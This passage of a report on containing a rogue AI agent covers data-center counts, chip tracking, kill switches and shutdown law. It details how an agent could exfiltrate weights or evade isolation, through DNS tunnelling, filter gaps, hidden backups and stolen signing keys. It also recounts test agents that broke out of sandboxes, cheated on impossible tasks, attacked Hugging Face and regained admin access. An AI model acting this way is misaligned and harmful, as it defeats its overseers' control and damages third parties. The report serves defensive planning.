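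The table compares what is known with a simple upper limit, the number of sites if the 20 million H100-equivalents were split into clusters of exactly the threshold size.

| Accelerators at the site (H100-equivalents) | Sites identified | Estimate of the world total | Upper limit from dividing the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 25 (June 2026) | No estimate | 200 |
| 1,000 or more | No count | No estimate | 20,000 |
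| 8 or more | No count | No estimate | 2.5 million |

The true numbers must be well below these limits, since large sites hold so much of the stock. But there could still be many small sites. As a made-up example, if only 1 percent of the stock were in eight-accelerator servers at separate addresses, there would be 25,000 addresses, more than DC Hub's whole directory lists. They could include university departments, engineering offices, hospitals and small hosting firms. Any one of them could run a copy of a model like Mistral Large 4.

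Shared data centers would make small companies' servers somewhat easier to isolate. Pilz and Heim estimate that such facilities host 30 to 50 percent of all computer hardware, and one building might contain the servers of dozens of small companies. The facility's operator controls the power and cooling, so responders could isolate those servers without finding each owner. Everyone else in the building would lose service if the operator couldn't tell which racks to switch off.

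Even so, the eight-accelerator list would be too long for responders to work through in a crisis, under any plausible estimate of how many facilities are shared. If an agent is dangerous only with 100,000 accelerators, responders have at most a couple of hundred places to check, and most of them are probably already known. The location premise fails if one server is enough, because responders then have no list of places to check.

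### Computers outside data centers

The 20 million figure covers dedicated AI accelerators, not gaming graphics cards, workstations or computers such as recent Macs, in which the processor and graphics chip share one large memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the count focuses on five large chip designers, starts in 2022 at the earliest and includes chips that buyers have received but not yet installed.

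The table below gives a rough comparison. Every number for hardware outside data centers is a round figure assumed for illustration. The accelerator row is based on an assumed 80 GB of memory per H100-equivalent, which is roughly right for many newer chips too.

| Type of hardware | Number | Memory each | Total memory | Total arithmetic (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI accelerators, end of 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents | 80 GB | 1.6 billion GB | 20 million |
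| Recent gaming cards | 100 million | 12 GB | 1.2 billion GB | 10 million, at a tenth of an H100 each |
| Workstation cards | 5 million | 32 GB | 0.16 billion GB | 1 million, at a fifth each |
| Computers with large shared memory | 10 million | 64 GB | 0.64 billion GB | 0.2 million, at a fiftieth each |

On these assumptions, the machines outside data centers have about 2 billion GB of suitable memory, a quarter more than the accelerators, and a little over half the accelerators' arithmetic capacity. If there were only 50 million gaming cards, the memory total would fall to 1.4 billion GB, slightly less than the accelerators have. The two stocks seem broadly similar in size, but the assumptions are too rough to tell which is larger.

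These totals greatly overstate what an agent could do with the scattered machines. The memory is divided into small pieces, which a model has to fit into. Even at 4 bits, a 27B model is slightly too large for one of the illustrative 12 GB gaming cards. Splitting a model across homes means sending data over home internet connections, which are far slower than the links inside a server. The shared-memory computers have room for larger models, but in the table they have only 1 percent as much arithmetic capacity as the accelerators, compared with 40 percent as much memory, so they would be slow to read long documents.

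The owners also use their computers or switch them off, and the agent has to break into each one. Suppose it took over one in a thousand of the gaming cards and could use each for a quarter of the day (these figures are also made up). It would have 100,000 machines with an average output of 2,500 H100-equivalents, roughly a six-hundredth of Colossus 2. An AI company would consider that a small cluster. But removing every copy of the agent from 100,000 separate homes and offices would be much harder than removing it from Colossus 2, which has one owner and a known address.

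The comparison is therefore somewhat reassuring about how much computing power an agent would have outside data centers, but hardly reassuring about how many places it could be.

### Keeping the list current

A list of sites would go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If sales had always grown at that rate, about half of all existing capacity would have been delivered in the last nine months. Many new chips go into sites already on the list, but others go into new ones. Epoch's own list has improved faster than the stock of chips has grown. In November 2025, the list had 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the chips delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

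Four kinds of record could help keep a list current, and they differ in what they would tell responders.

Sales records are the easiest to obtain, because sellers already keep them. American export rules require exporters to keep records for five years, and sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Ordinary sales within the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are, don't need a licence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates notes that NVIDIA's top four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. A government could trace that half with a few requests. Tracing the other half would take more work, especially because NVIDIA often delivers chips to companies that build them into servers and resell them, and its records may not show where those chips end up.

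Registration would solve that problem in principle. Each accelerator would have a serial number linked to an owner and an address, and the owner would report any sale or move, as car owners do in many countries. The United States had no such requirement as of 2025. A new requirement would have to cover millions of chips already sold, and owners who wanted to stay hidden would be the least likely to register theirs.

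Location verification would check a chip's reported address without relying on the owner. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further. The method could show that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but it wouldn't identify the building, which responders need to know before they can cut a cable. An owner could also disconnect the chip to keep it from replying, though inspectors would then at least know that something needed checking.

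Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification on export-controlled chips, but it had not become law by the end of that year. The bill targets smuggling, so it covers exported chips but not those that stay in the United States. A version written for containment would need to cover domestic chips too, and would probably meet much more resistance.

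Customer checks by cloud companies would show who is renting AI chips. These checks matter when an agent rents computing under a false name, because the data center's owner may not know what the customer is running. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses American computing without similar checks. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. Customer checks would therefore miss more than half of those chips, including all those that companies keep for their own use. A rule limited to foreign customers would also miss an agent using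 a stolen American identity.

If governments adopted all four, they would have a good picture of the large sites and a patchy one of small servers.

### Smuggled and resold chips

American sales records don't account for the many chips that have been smuggled abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The low end is close to what indictments and press investigations have documented. The median would be about a third of China's total computing capacity, enough for more than 80,000 servers with eight accelerators each.

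Trade figures and online listings give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. From the sellers' stated stock, CNAS (2025) estimated that they together had about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. A typical server listing offered around 1,200 GPUs, so many of these chips probably went to buyers with a proper data center.

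Smuggled chips may be less of a problem for containment than they seem. Buyers hide them from American officials, but a data center full of them still needs a grid connection, and the Chinese government may know exactly where it is. American responders would need Beijing's help to reach it, just as they would for China's legal data centers.

Small numbers of chips are easier to lose track of, because the best public estimates have errors far larger than even a large cluster. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to a mistake that had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5 percent, which is the equivalent of 125,000 servers with eight H100s each. For most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. An audit that compares total sales with known sites therefore could not detect a few thousand missing servers.

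Legal resale may widen this gap more than smuggling does. AI chips generally last several years, and large cloud companies have good reason to replace them with faster ones before they wear out. Some of the old servers will probably go to smaller buyers. A used server with eight H100s can still run the same models, and a small firm that buys one in the United States doesn't have to tell anyone where it is.

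## Ways to cut off a data center, and who could order it

Once responders know where an agent is running, their options range from closing one account to switching off a whole building. The milder measures take minutes and harm few other people, but they depend on software that a capable agent might have tampered with. Cutting the site's cables or power would be harder for an agent to resist, but it would also cut off service for everyone else who uses the site.

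The times in the table are rough estimates. They start when someone decides to act, and they assume that trained staff are available.

| Measure | Who acts | Time needed | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a customer or a model | AI provider or cloud company | Seconds to minutes | The agent's queries, or its rented machines | Stored files, and accounts elsewhere |
| Block outbound traffic | Network staff | Minutes to hours | Most contact with outside machines | The running agent, and any route the filter misses |
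| Cut all network links | Site operator or its carriers | Minutes to hours | All contact with outside machines | The running agent |
| Cut power | Site operator, with the utility's help | Minutes to hours | All computing at the site | The weights on disk |
| Disable chips remotely | For most chips, nobody outside the operator | Up to one licence period, in proposed schemes | Computing on those chips | The weights on disk, and chips without the feature |

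### Closing accounts and withdrawing models

If an agent uses a model hosted by a provider, the provider can cut it off by closing its account, or cut off every agent using that model by withdrawing it from all customers. If an agent runs its own copy of the weights on rented accelerators, the cloud company can suspend the rented machines. Pausing a machine rather than deleting it preserves the contents of its memory, which could show investigators what the agent was doing.

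The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mostly about this kind of measure. The bill would make certain companies keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, block suspicious accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down. They might also have to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which would spare customers much of the disruption if the earlier version doesn't misbehave in the same way.

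An agent inside a developer's own research cluster may have obtained administrator passwords, though, and could use them to open new accounts or restart machines that staff had paused. Suspension should work well against an agent with an ordinary customer's access and badly against one that controls the provider's administrative tools.

### Blocking traffic and cutting cables

To block outbound traffic, network staff set a firewall to refuse connections that start inside the site. Setting the rule takes minutes, but staff may spend hours deciding which services need exceptions to keep working. A common setup still allows replies to requests from outside, because a website couldn't work without them. An agent could send data out in those replies if it had a machine outside to make the requests.

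Even a strict filter often lets computers look up internet addresses through the domain name system (DNS), and an agent can hide data in the names it looks up. If each lookup carried 150 bytes and the agent made 1,000 lookups per second, it would need 25 hours to send out a 13.5 GB model and about 47 days to send out the 610 GB file of Mistral Large 4, but it could send a short instruction almost instantly. Such a filter might therefore keep a large model's weights inside for weeks without stopping the agent from directing machines outside. A filter at the edge of the site also would not stop the agent from attacking other machines within the site.

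Cutting every network link is more reliable, if staff find them all. A large site usually has fiber lines from several carriers, private lines to the company's other data centers, and a separate connection that engineers use when the main network fails. The operator can switch off the routers remotely within minutes. Sending a technician to unplug the cables is slower, but the agent can't plug them back in.

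A company can isolate its own data centers quickly, as Facebook did by accident in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected its data centers from one another and from the internet. Engineers also lost remote access, so some had to travel to the buildings, and Facebook's services were down for about six hours. A company that isolated its data centers deliberately would want staff in each building beforehand.

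Computers at a disconnected site keep running, so the agent could continue any task that needs no outside information. It could also hide copies of itself in the site's backups in case the links are restored. These are good reasons to cut the power soon after disconnecting the site. Investigators might prefer to wait, because observing the agent while it runs can help them learn how it works and what it has done.

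### Cutting the power

The electricity company can't stop a typical data center by itself. When the grid fails, batteries take over until diesel generators start, and the generators often have enough fuel for a day or more. Some large AI sites also produce their own electricity with gas turbines. The operator would also have to stop the generators and disconnect the batteries. Some computer rooms have an emergency button that cuts every supply at once, but many operators avoid installing one because somebody might press it by mistake. Without a button, staff have to open the circuit breakers room by room.

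Losing power erases the accelerators' working memory, including the context of every running session, but it doesn't erase the disks, and many systems are set up to resume their jobs once power returns. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests disconnecting the network before restoring power, and giving AI data centers a "safe mode" to start in while staff check them. It also says that replacing the computing and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the agent was gone, but that this would be unlikely to happen after a lesser disaster. At a single site, staff could replace only the disks and keep the far more expensive accelerators, if they trusted the chips' built-in software.

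Switching off many sites at once could destabilise the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power simultaneously after a fault, and demand fell by around 1,500 MW. Grid operators had to reduce generation to compensate. The AI sites in Epoch AI's database have more than 13 times that capacity in total, though several separate grids supply them. Responders could avoid the problem by shutting sites down in stages, but this would take longer. Stopping the chips with software wouldn't avoid it, because demand would still fall.

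### Disabling chips from a distance

An off switch built into the chip would work even if responders didn't know where the chip was. For most chips now in use, only the operator can do something similar, by powering them down with an administrative command. An agent with the operator's passwords could reverse that command. NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have them.

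Under one proposal, a chip would work only while it held an unexpired licence signed with a secret key, and the issuer could disable the chip by refusing to sign the next licence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests a similar rule for robots, which would need regular authorisation that their hardware enforces and software can't override.

How quickly the chips stop depends on how long their licences last. If licences lasted a week and their expiry dates were evenly spread, half the chips would stop within three and a half days and the last after seven. Hourly licences would stop them much faster, but an hour-long fault at the issuer could stop every chip in the scheme. An agent that stole the signing key could keep its own chips running. Foreign buyers would also have a strong reason to buy chips that another government couldn't switch off.

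Most existing chips would probably never get the feature. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would still provide a quarter of the capacity after eighteen months. They would have the computing power of about 20 million H100s, minus any that had worn out, and an agent needs only a few.

### Shutting down the internet

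If an agent had spread to too many places to isolate, responders might try to cut the connections between them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways to do this.

One way to cut off data centers is to disrupt routing. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To do this, the US government would need control of nearly all of those carriers, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring systems might also undo the change, and a capable agent might find routes through smaller networks.

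Vermeer finds DNS a somewhat more practical target. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An agent could also bypass DNS by using numerical addresses, which are inconvenient mainly for people.

The remaining way is to physically disable submarine cables and exchange points, where networks connect to one another. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. However, satellites, connections within countries and companies' private lines would still work, and Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be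 useful.

The paper concludes that a shutdown is unlikely to be fully effective and could severely harm essential services. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

This is weak evidence against isolating data centers. Vermeer looked only at measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach, and he deliberately left out local ones such as cutting power to data centers. He suggests that if authorities could identify specific targets, local power cuts would be better than one option he did study, detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Being better than that option is little support for power cuts, and a list of targets would probably be incomplete in his scenario because the agent is already spreading worldwide.

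Most AI computing capacity is probably in 500 to 2,000 data centers, and there are about as many internet exchange points. But shutting down only some of the data centers would help more than shutting down only some of the exchange points, because each data center lost leaves the agent with fewer chips, while internet traffic can move to lines that are still open.

### Isolation in response plans

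*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers measures up to isolating a single facility. Class 1 includes shutting down clusters or cloud regions and disrupting networks. Class 2 is a widespread shutdown of power or production that could endanger billions of people. Each higher class needs approval from a higher authority.

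Under this scheme, cutting the power to one building is less severe than disconnecting a whole cloud region from the network, so the number of sites matters more than the method. According to the framework, few cases are likely to fall in between, because an agent that can't be stopped at one data center has probably spread widely. That seems too simple, because an agent with stolen accounts at three cloud companies would fall between one facility and a whole region, and responders might meet such a case before a global one.

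The framework says the harm from an incident should be about as large as the harm the response would cause before the response moves up a class. It also says measures against an agent that resists control should stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. These rules are in tension because isolation does more damage the longer verification takes, so officials would have to guess at the start how long verification will take.

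RAND has also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

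Players considered isolating possibly compromised data centers a "no-regret" option, meaning that it made sense whoever was behind the attack. It could therefore start before anyone knew who was responsible. Many of the players' other preferred responses were incompatible with each other. If China was responsible, the players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if rogue agents were responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

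The players were less confident that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted estimates of the side effects, which nobody had. But their doubts were mainly about vehicles, robots and industrial controls. A few large data-center companies should be easier to reach than the owners of all those machines. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to do than of what would work. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and the scenario's writers decided how far the agents had spread.

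Officials would also have to decide when an incident is serious enough to act on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

### Who can give the order

A company can switch off its own servers without anyone's permission, and cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer who endangers others. Governments need legal power mainly for cases where the company refuses or hesitates.

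American law already provides some authority to cut off a data center. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire-communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. It is doubtful whether this power covers a data center, or applies to an agent that no country controls. A judge can issue a warrant to seize particular servers, but investigators first need evidence about those servers.

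The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency lists possible triggers, including sabotage of a shutdown instruction by the system, unauthorised access by the system to its own weights, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out and would have to preserve the weights, which would help investigators but leave a copy of the system even after a complete shutdown.

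Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the AI system in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be ruinous for the smallest of them. A hypothetical company earning $50 billion a year would take in $20 million every three and a half hours and might pay the fine while it argued in court.

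The bill would cover hosted-model agents much better than self-hosted ones. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that the operator offers to others. At the illustrative price of $4 per accelerator-hour, the 3,800 chips that trained Mistral Large 4 would have to run for about nine months to reach $100 million. Somebody running downloaded or stolen weights on a rented server wouldn't have $500 million in revenue from them. The cloud company that owned the server apparently wouldn't have to do anything either, unless it qualified because of another system.

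Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured tests, and that the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began in one, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill as written might not have applied to that breach.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about speed, since a company can act on its own systems before a cabinet secretary finishes consulting two other officials. But the bill would also require companies to build shutdown controls in advance, and it would give the government a way to respond to a company that won't use them. Thierer also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum.

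Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26, 2026, that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3, 2027. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it. It may do better then, because Democrats take control of the House in January and Lieu joins their leadership.

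Other attempts have not got much further. In the Senate, an effort to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act failed on September 16. Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on AI. Such orders mainly direct state agencies, and Newsom has no authority over sites in Tennessee or Texas, where some of the largest AI data centers are. California does have some influence over the companies headquartered in the state.

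The British government rejected an amendment that would have created a kill switch, but ministers might try to use broader powers they already have. The Communications Act 2003 lets them have a network or service suspended to protect public safety or national security, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows temporary emergency regulations. Neither law was written with AI in mind, so an operator could challenge an order in court while the agent was still running.

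### What a US order cannot reach

An American order could stop many machines abroad, because the five American companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power can generally shut down their foreign servers from the United States. However, the host country might object, or local law might require the company to keep a service running.

The US government has no such power over machines owned by Chinese companies, which hold about 5% of the world's total, or by other foreign companies, universities and governments.

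The United States could tell American carriers to stop exchanging traffic with a foreign site. This would remove the direct connection, but the agent could still reach networks in other countries, and perhaps American networks through them. To do more, the United States would have to attack the site or persuade the foreign government to act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* acknowledges that no country could manage a widespread incident without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. One of the main limitations it lists is that it does not discuss international coordination.

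Countries would find it hard to arrange cooperation in the middle of a crisis. A government that receives an urgent request to switch off its best data centers might suspect a trick, especially if American data centers are still running. Each side would want proof that the other had shut down. Infrared satellite images might provide some, because a site that stops computing soon stops giving off heat, but they wouldn't show a few servers still running in a basement. Vermeer concludes that planning with partners before a crisis could make options available that no country has on its own. For data centers, that might mean agreeing in advance on which sites to isolate and what evidence would justify it.

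### Hospitals and firms on the same site

A general cloud data center may store a hospital's patient records and process a retailer's payments in the same building as an AI company's accelerators. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could lose services they depend on if the government orders a shutdown. Government agencies use the same cloud companies, so an order could also disable defenders' AI tools and some of the offices that have to respond to the crisis.

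A selective cut could avoid much of this harm. Most hospital and payment software runs on ordinary processors, so the operator could switch off only the accelerator racks and leave patient records available. Hospitals would still lose any AI service that ran on those racks, such as one that helps read scans. The agent's control program might also keep running on an ordinary server, without its model.

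Seizures can cut off businesses that aren't under investigation. In April 2009, FBI agents working on a fraud case removed equipment from a Dallas data center, and dozens of uninvolved businesses lost access to their email and data. Taking too much is often safer for investigators than leaving something important behind, and they would have even more reason to take too much if an AI agent could copy itself.

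Suppose isolating the suspect racks costs other customers $1 million a day, isolating the whole building costs them $50 million a day, and investigators estimate a 5 percent chance that there is another copy elsewhere in the building. On these made-up figures, the wider cut is worth it only if a missed copy would do more than $980 million of harm a day. An agent that sends spam would do far less harm than that, but one helping to build a biological weapon might do more, so the case for a selective cut is weakest against the most dangerous agents.

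The harm per site also rises as responders isolate more sites. Many cloud customers can run their software in several buildings, so when one fails, the work moves to the others. If responders isolated a whole region, customers who had paid for backup only within that region would lose their backup too. If they isolated every large site, customers would have nowhere to move their work. Isolating 100 sites could do far more than 100 times the harm of isolating one. This is a serious objection to the plan in the containment argument to disconnect them all.

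Preparation can prevent some of the harm. Operators could keep accelerators on separate power and network circuits, and hospitals could practise working without their cloud services. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable. Preparation would also limit the damage from a false alarm, including one that an agent or a hostile government staged to get a country to switch off its own services.

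## Whether the cut can come before copies leave

Cutting off a data center contains an agent only if no usable copy of its weights has left by then. Defenders need time to detect the agent, and more time to decide on a cut and carry it out. Meanwhile, the agent needs time to copy its weights somewhere the defenders can't reach. The defenders win this race if:

detection time + decision and cutting time < copying time

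The race to cut off the data center before the weights are copied out starts when the agent gains access to the weights file. Most agents start without that access because their commands run on a different machine from the model. If an agent first has to break into the storage system, defenders have more time and more chances to notice it.

### How long weights take to copy

The copying time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the link:

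time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

The 8 is there because a byte has 8 bits and network speeds count bits. The table applies the formula to four models.

| Weights | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B at 4 bits, 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | Under 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 119B at 8 bits, 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
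| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, 610 GB | 14 hours | 81 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hypothetical 10T at 4 bits, 5 TB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

These times assume that the agent has the whole link to itself. Real 4-bit files tend to be a quarter larger than 4 bits per parameter implies, so the 10T model would take about 14 hours to transfer at 1 Gbit/s.

Large weights are easier to contain than small ones. Copying 5 TB of weights takes 11 hours even if the transfer fills a 1 Gbit/s link, which is hard to miss on a traffic graph and gives staff time to decide what to do and disconnect the cable. If they interrupt the transfer at 90 percent, the incomplete copy is probably useless, though the agent might resume later by another route. The receiving side also needs 5 TB of storage and, to run the model, about ten servers. A 13.5 GB file takes less than two minutes to copy over the same link,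 which is too fast for any plan that waits for a human decision.

Links inside a company can be much faster than 1 Gbit/s. At 400 Gbit/s, a plausible speed for a private line between two large AI sites, copying 5 TB takes 100 seconds. The agent's weights could therefore reach another building before staff isolate the first. If the company controls both buildings, it can still contain the agent, but it has to cut off every site the private lines reach.

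### Slowing the link

Developers can lengthen the copying time by limiting outbound data. Rearranging the formula gives the speed below which defenders still win:

speed limit = file size × 8 ÷ (detection time + decision and cutting time)

If defenders need 14 days in total, the limit for a 5 TB file is 33 Mbit/s. For a 13.5 GB file it is 0.09 Mbit/s, which is too slow for almost any online service.

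A limit of 33 Mbit/s still allows heavy use of a language model, because the model's output is mostly text. At the throughput NVIDIA claimed for Mistral Large 3, one rack would produce about 600,000 tokens per second, or roughly 19 Mbit/s at 4 bytes per token. An agent that took over all of that outbound traffic would need 24 days to send out 5 TB.

But a site with 100 such racks needs 100 times as much bandwidth, and an agent that controlled all of it could send out the file in about six hours. So the limit has to apply to each machine that can read the weights, not just to the site as a whole. Developers also copy weights between data centers for ordinary reasons, and exceptions for those copies weaken the limit. A person can also get around it by carrying 5 TB out of the building on a portable drive.

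Neither large weights nor outbound limits help defenders if the model is already public, because the new machine can download the weights from a public site. The agent only has to send its notes, passwords and instructions, and a megabyte of those takes less than half a second even at 19 Mbit/s. The new machine would then need 81 minutes to download Mistral Large 4's weights at 1 Gbit/s, but defenders at the original site couldn't interrupt that download.

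Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack on its systems offers a harmless example of how freely public weights move. Commercial AI providers' safety filters could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware, where Z.ai could not have switched it off.

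### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents escaping a developer's controls, and it provides figures for detection and response. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent tries to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

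METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that supplied software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the test was scored. The research model powered about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

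The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident, with the entries for July 12 and 13 from METR.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package server, and an internal team sees signs of it around the same time |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that stopping it isn't necessary |
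| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that someone has taken over the package server, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents extract confidential data from a Hugging Face server |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at once |
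| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert about new activity inside OpenAI's network |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

Most of the attack ended early on July 12, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running. OpenAI's responders didn't stop the attack, and METR couldn't establish why the agents stopped. It suspects that some outside process killed them, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face dealt with the remaining agents on July 13 by cutting off their access. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them locked out of a customer's rented machine that they had taken over and were using as a base.

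Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its own software had carried out the attack.

Hugging Face, the victim, locked the agents out two to three days after the first leak of confidential data. At OpenAI, the developer, about eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to the shutdown. In that time, a 1 Gbit/s connection could send out 5 TB about 25 times, and even a 40 Mbit/s connection could send out one complete copy.

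### Would isolating OpenAI's computers have been enough?

The cut can probably come before copies of the model leave, at least in time to stop the agents. The research model was for internal use only, and the agents attacking Hugging Face were all test runs that OpenAI had started on infrastructure it controlled. They had spread their commands, but not their weights, to other companies' machines. The largest single file that OpenAI describes them moving was a 731 MB private dataset, which they brought into OpenAI's network, not out of it. A 5 TB model is almost 7,000 times as large.

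If OpenAI had halted the model on July 11, its agents would have stopped issuing instructions to Hugging Face's servers immediately. A small control program they had installed there would have kept running, checking for new commands every five seconds and finding none. Hugging Face would still have had to remove that program, replace its stolen passwords and rebuild the affected machines. Staff could have ended the test runs with software, without isolating thousands of data centers or cutting the power to even one.

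Cutting only the internet connection would have protected Hugging Face but left the agents active inside OpenAI, whose systems they also attacked. On July 19, agents in a new test run, powered by a different internal model, found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to the package server, and from there obtained administrator access to a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud. If OpenAI had stopped one group of agents but left their passwords and tools in place, another group could have used them to continue the attack.

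OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Preventing most of the damage would have required OpenAI to act on the day the attack began. It had more time to contain the agents, because their weights were still on its own hardware a week later.

The incident is weaker evidence about an agent that wants to escape, because these agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things," according to Fortune (2026). An agent trying to survive a shutdown would have had good reason to spend those eleven and a half days looking for its weights. They may not have been especially hard to find. In its cleanup, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed copies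 from their original research locations, so they had presumably been more widely accessible before.

### From alert to shutdown

OpenAI lost more time deciding how to respond than detecting the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The clearest was an alert on June 27. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were exchanging messages, but they thought the run could continue.

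A cut that takes minutes can also be wasted if staff restore the connection before they understand how the agents used it. In early July, OpenAI took the package server offline on the day it discovered the intrusion, revoked the agents' passwords, and had a rebuilt server running early the next morning. Agents got back onto the internet through another flaw less than two days later.

On July 19, responders took about five and a half hours after the alert to stop the test runs. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. In five and a half hours, a 1 Gbit/s link could carry 2.5 TB, enough for half of the 10T model in the table or four copies of Mistral Large 4.

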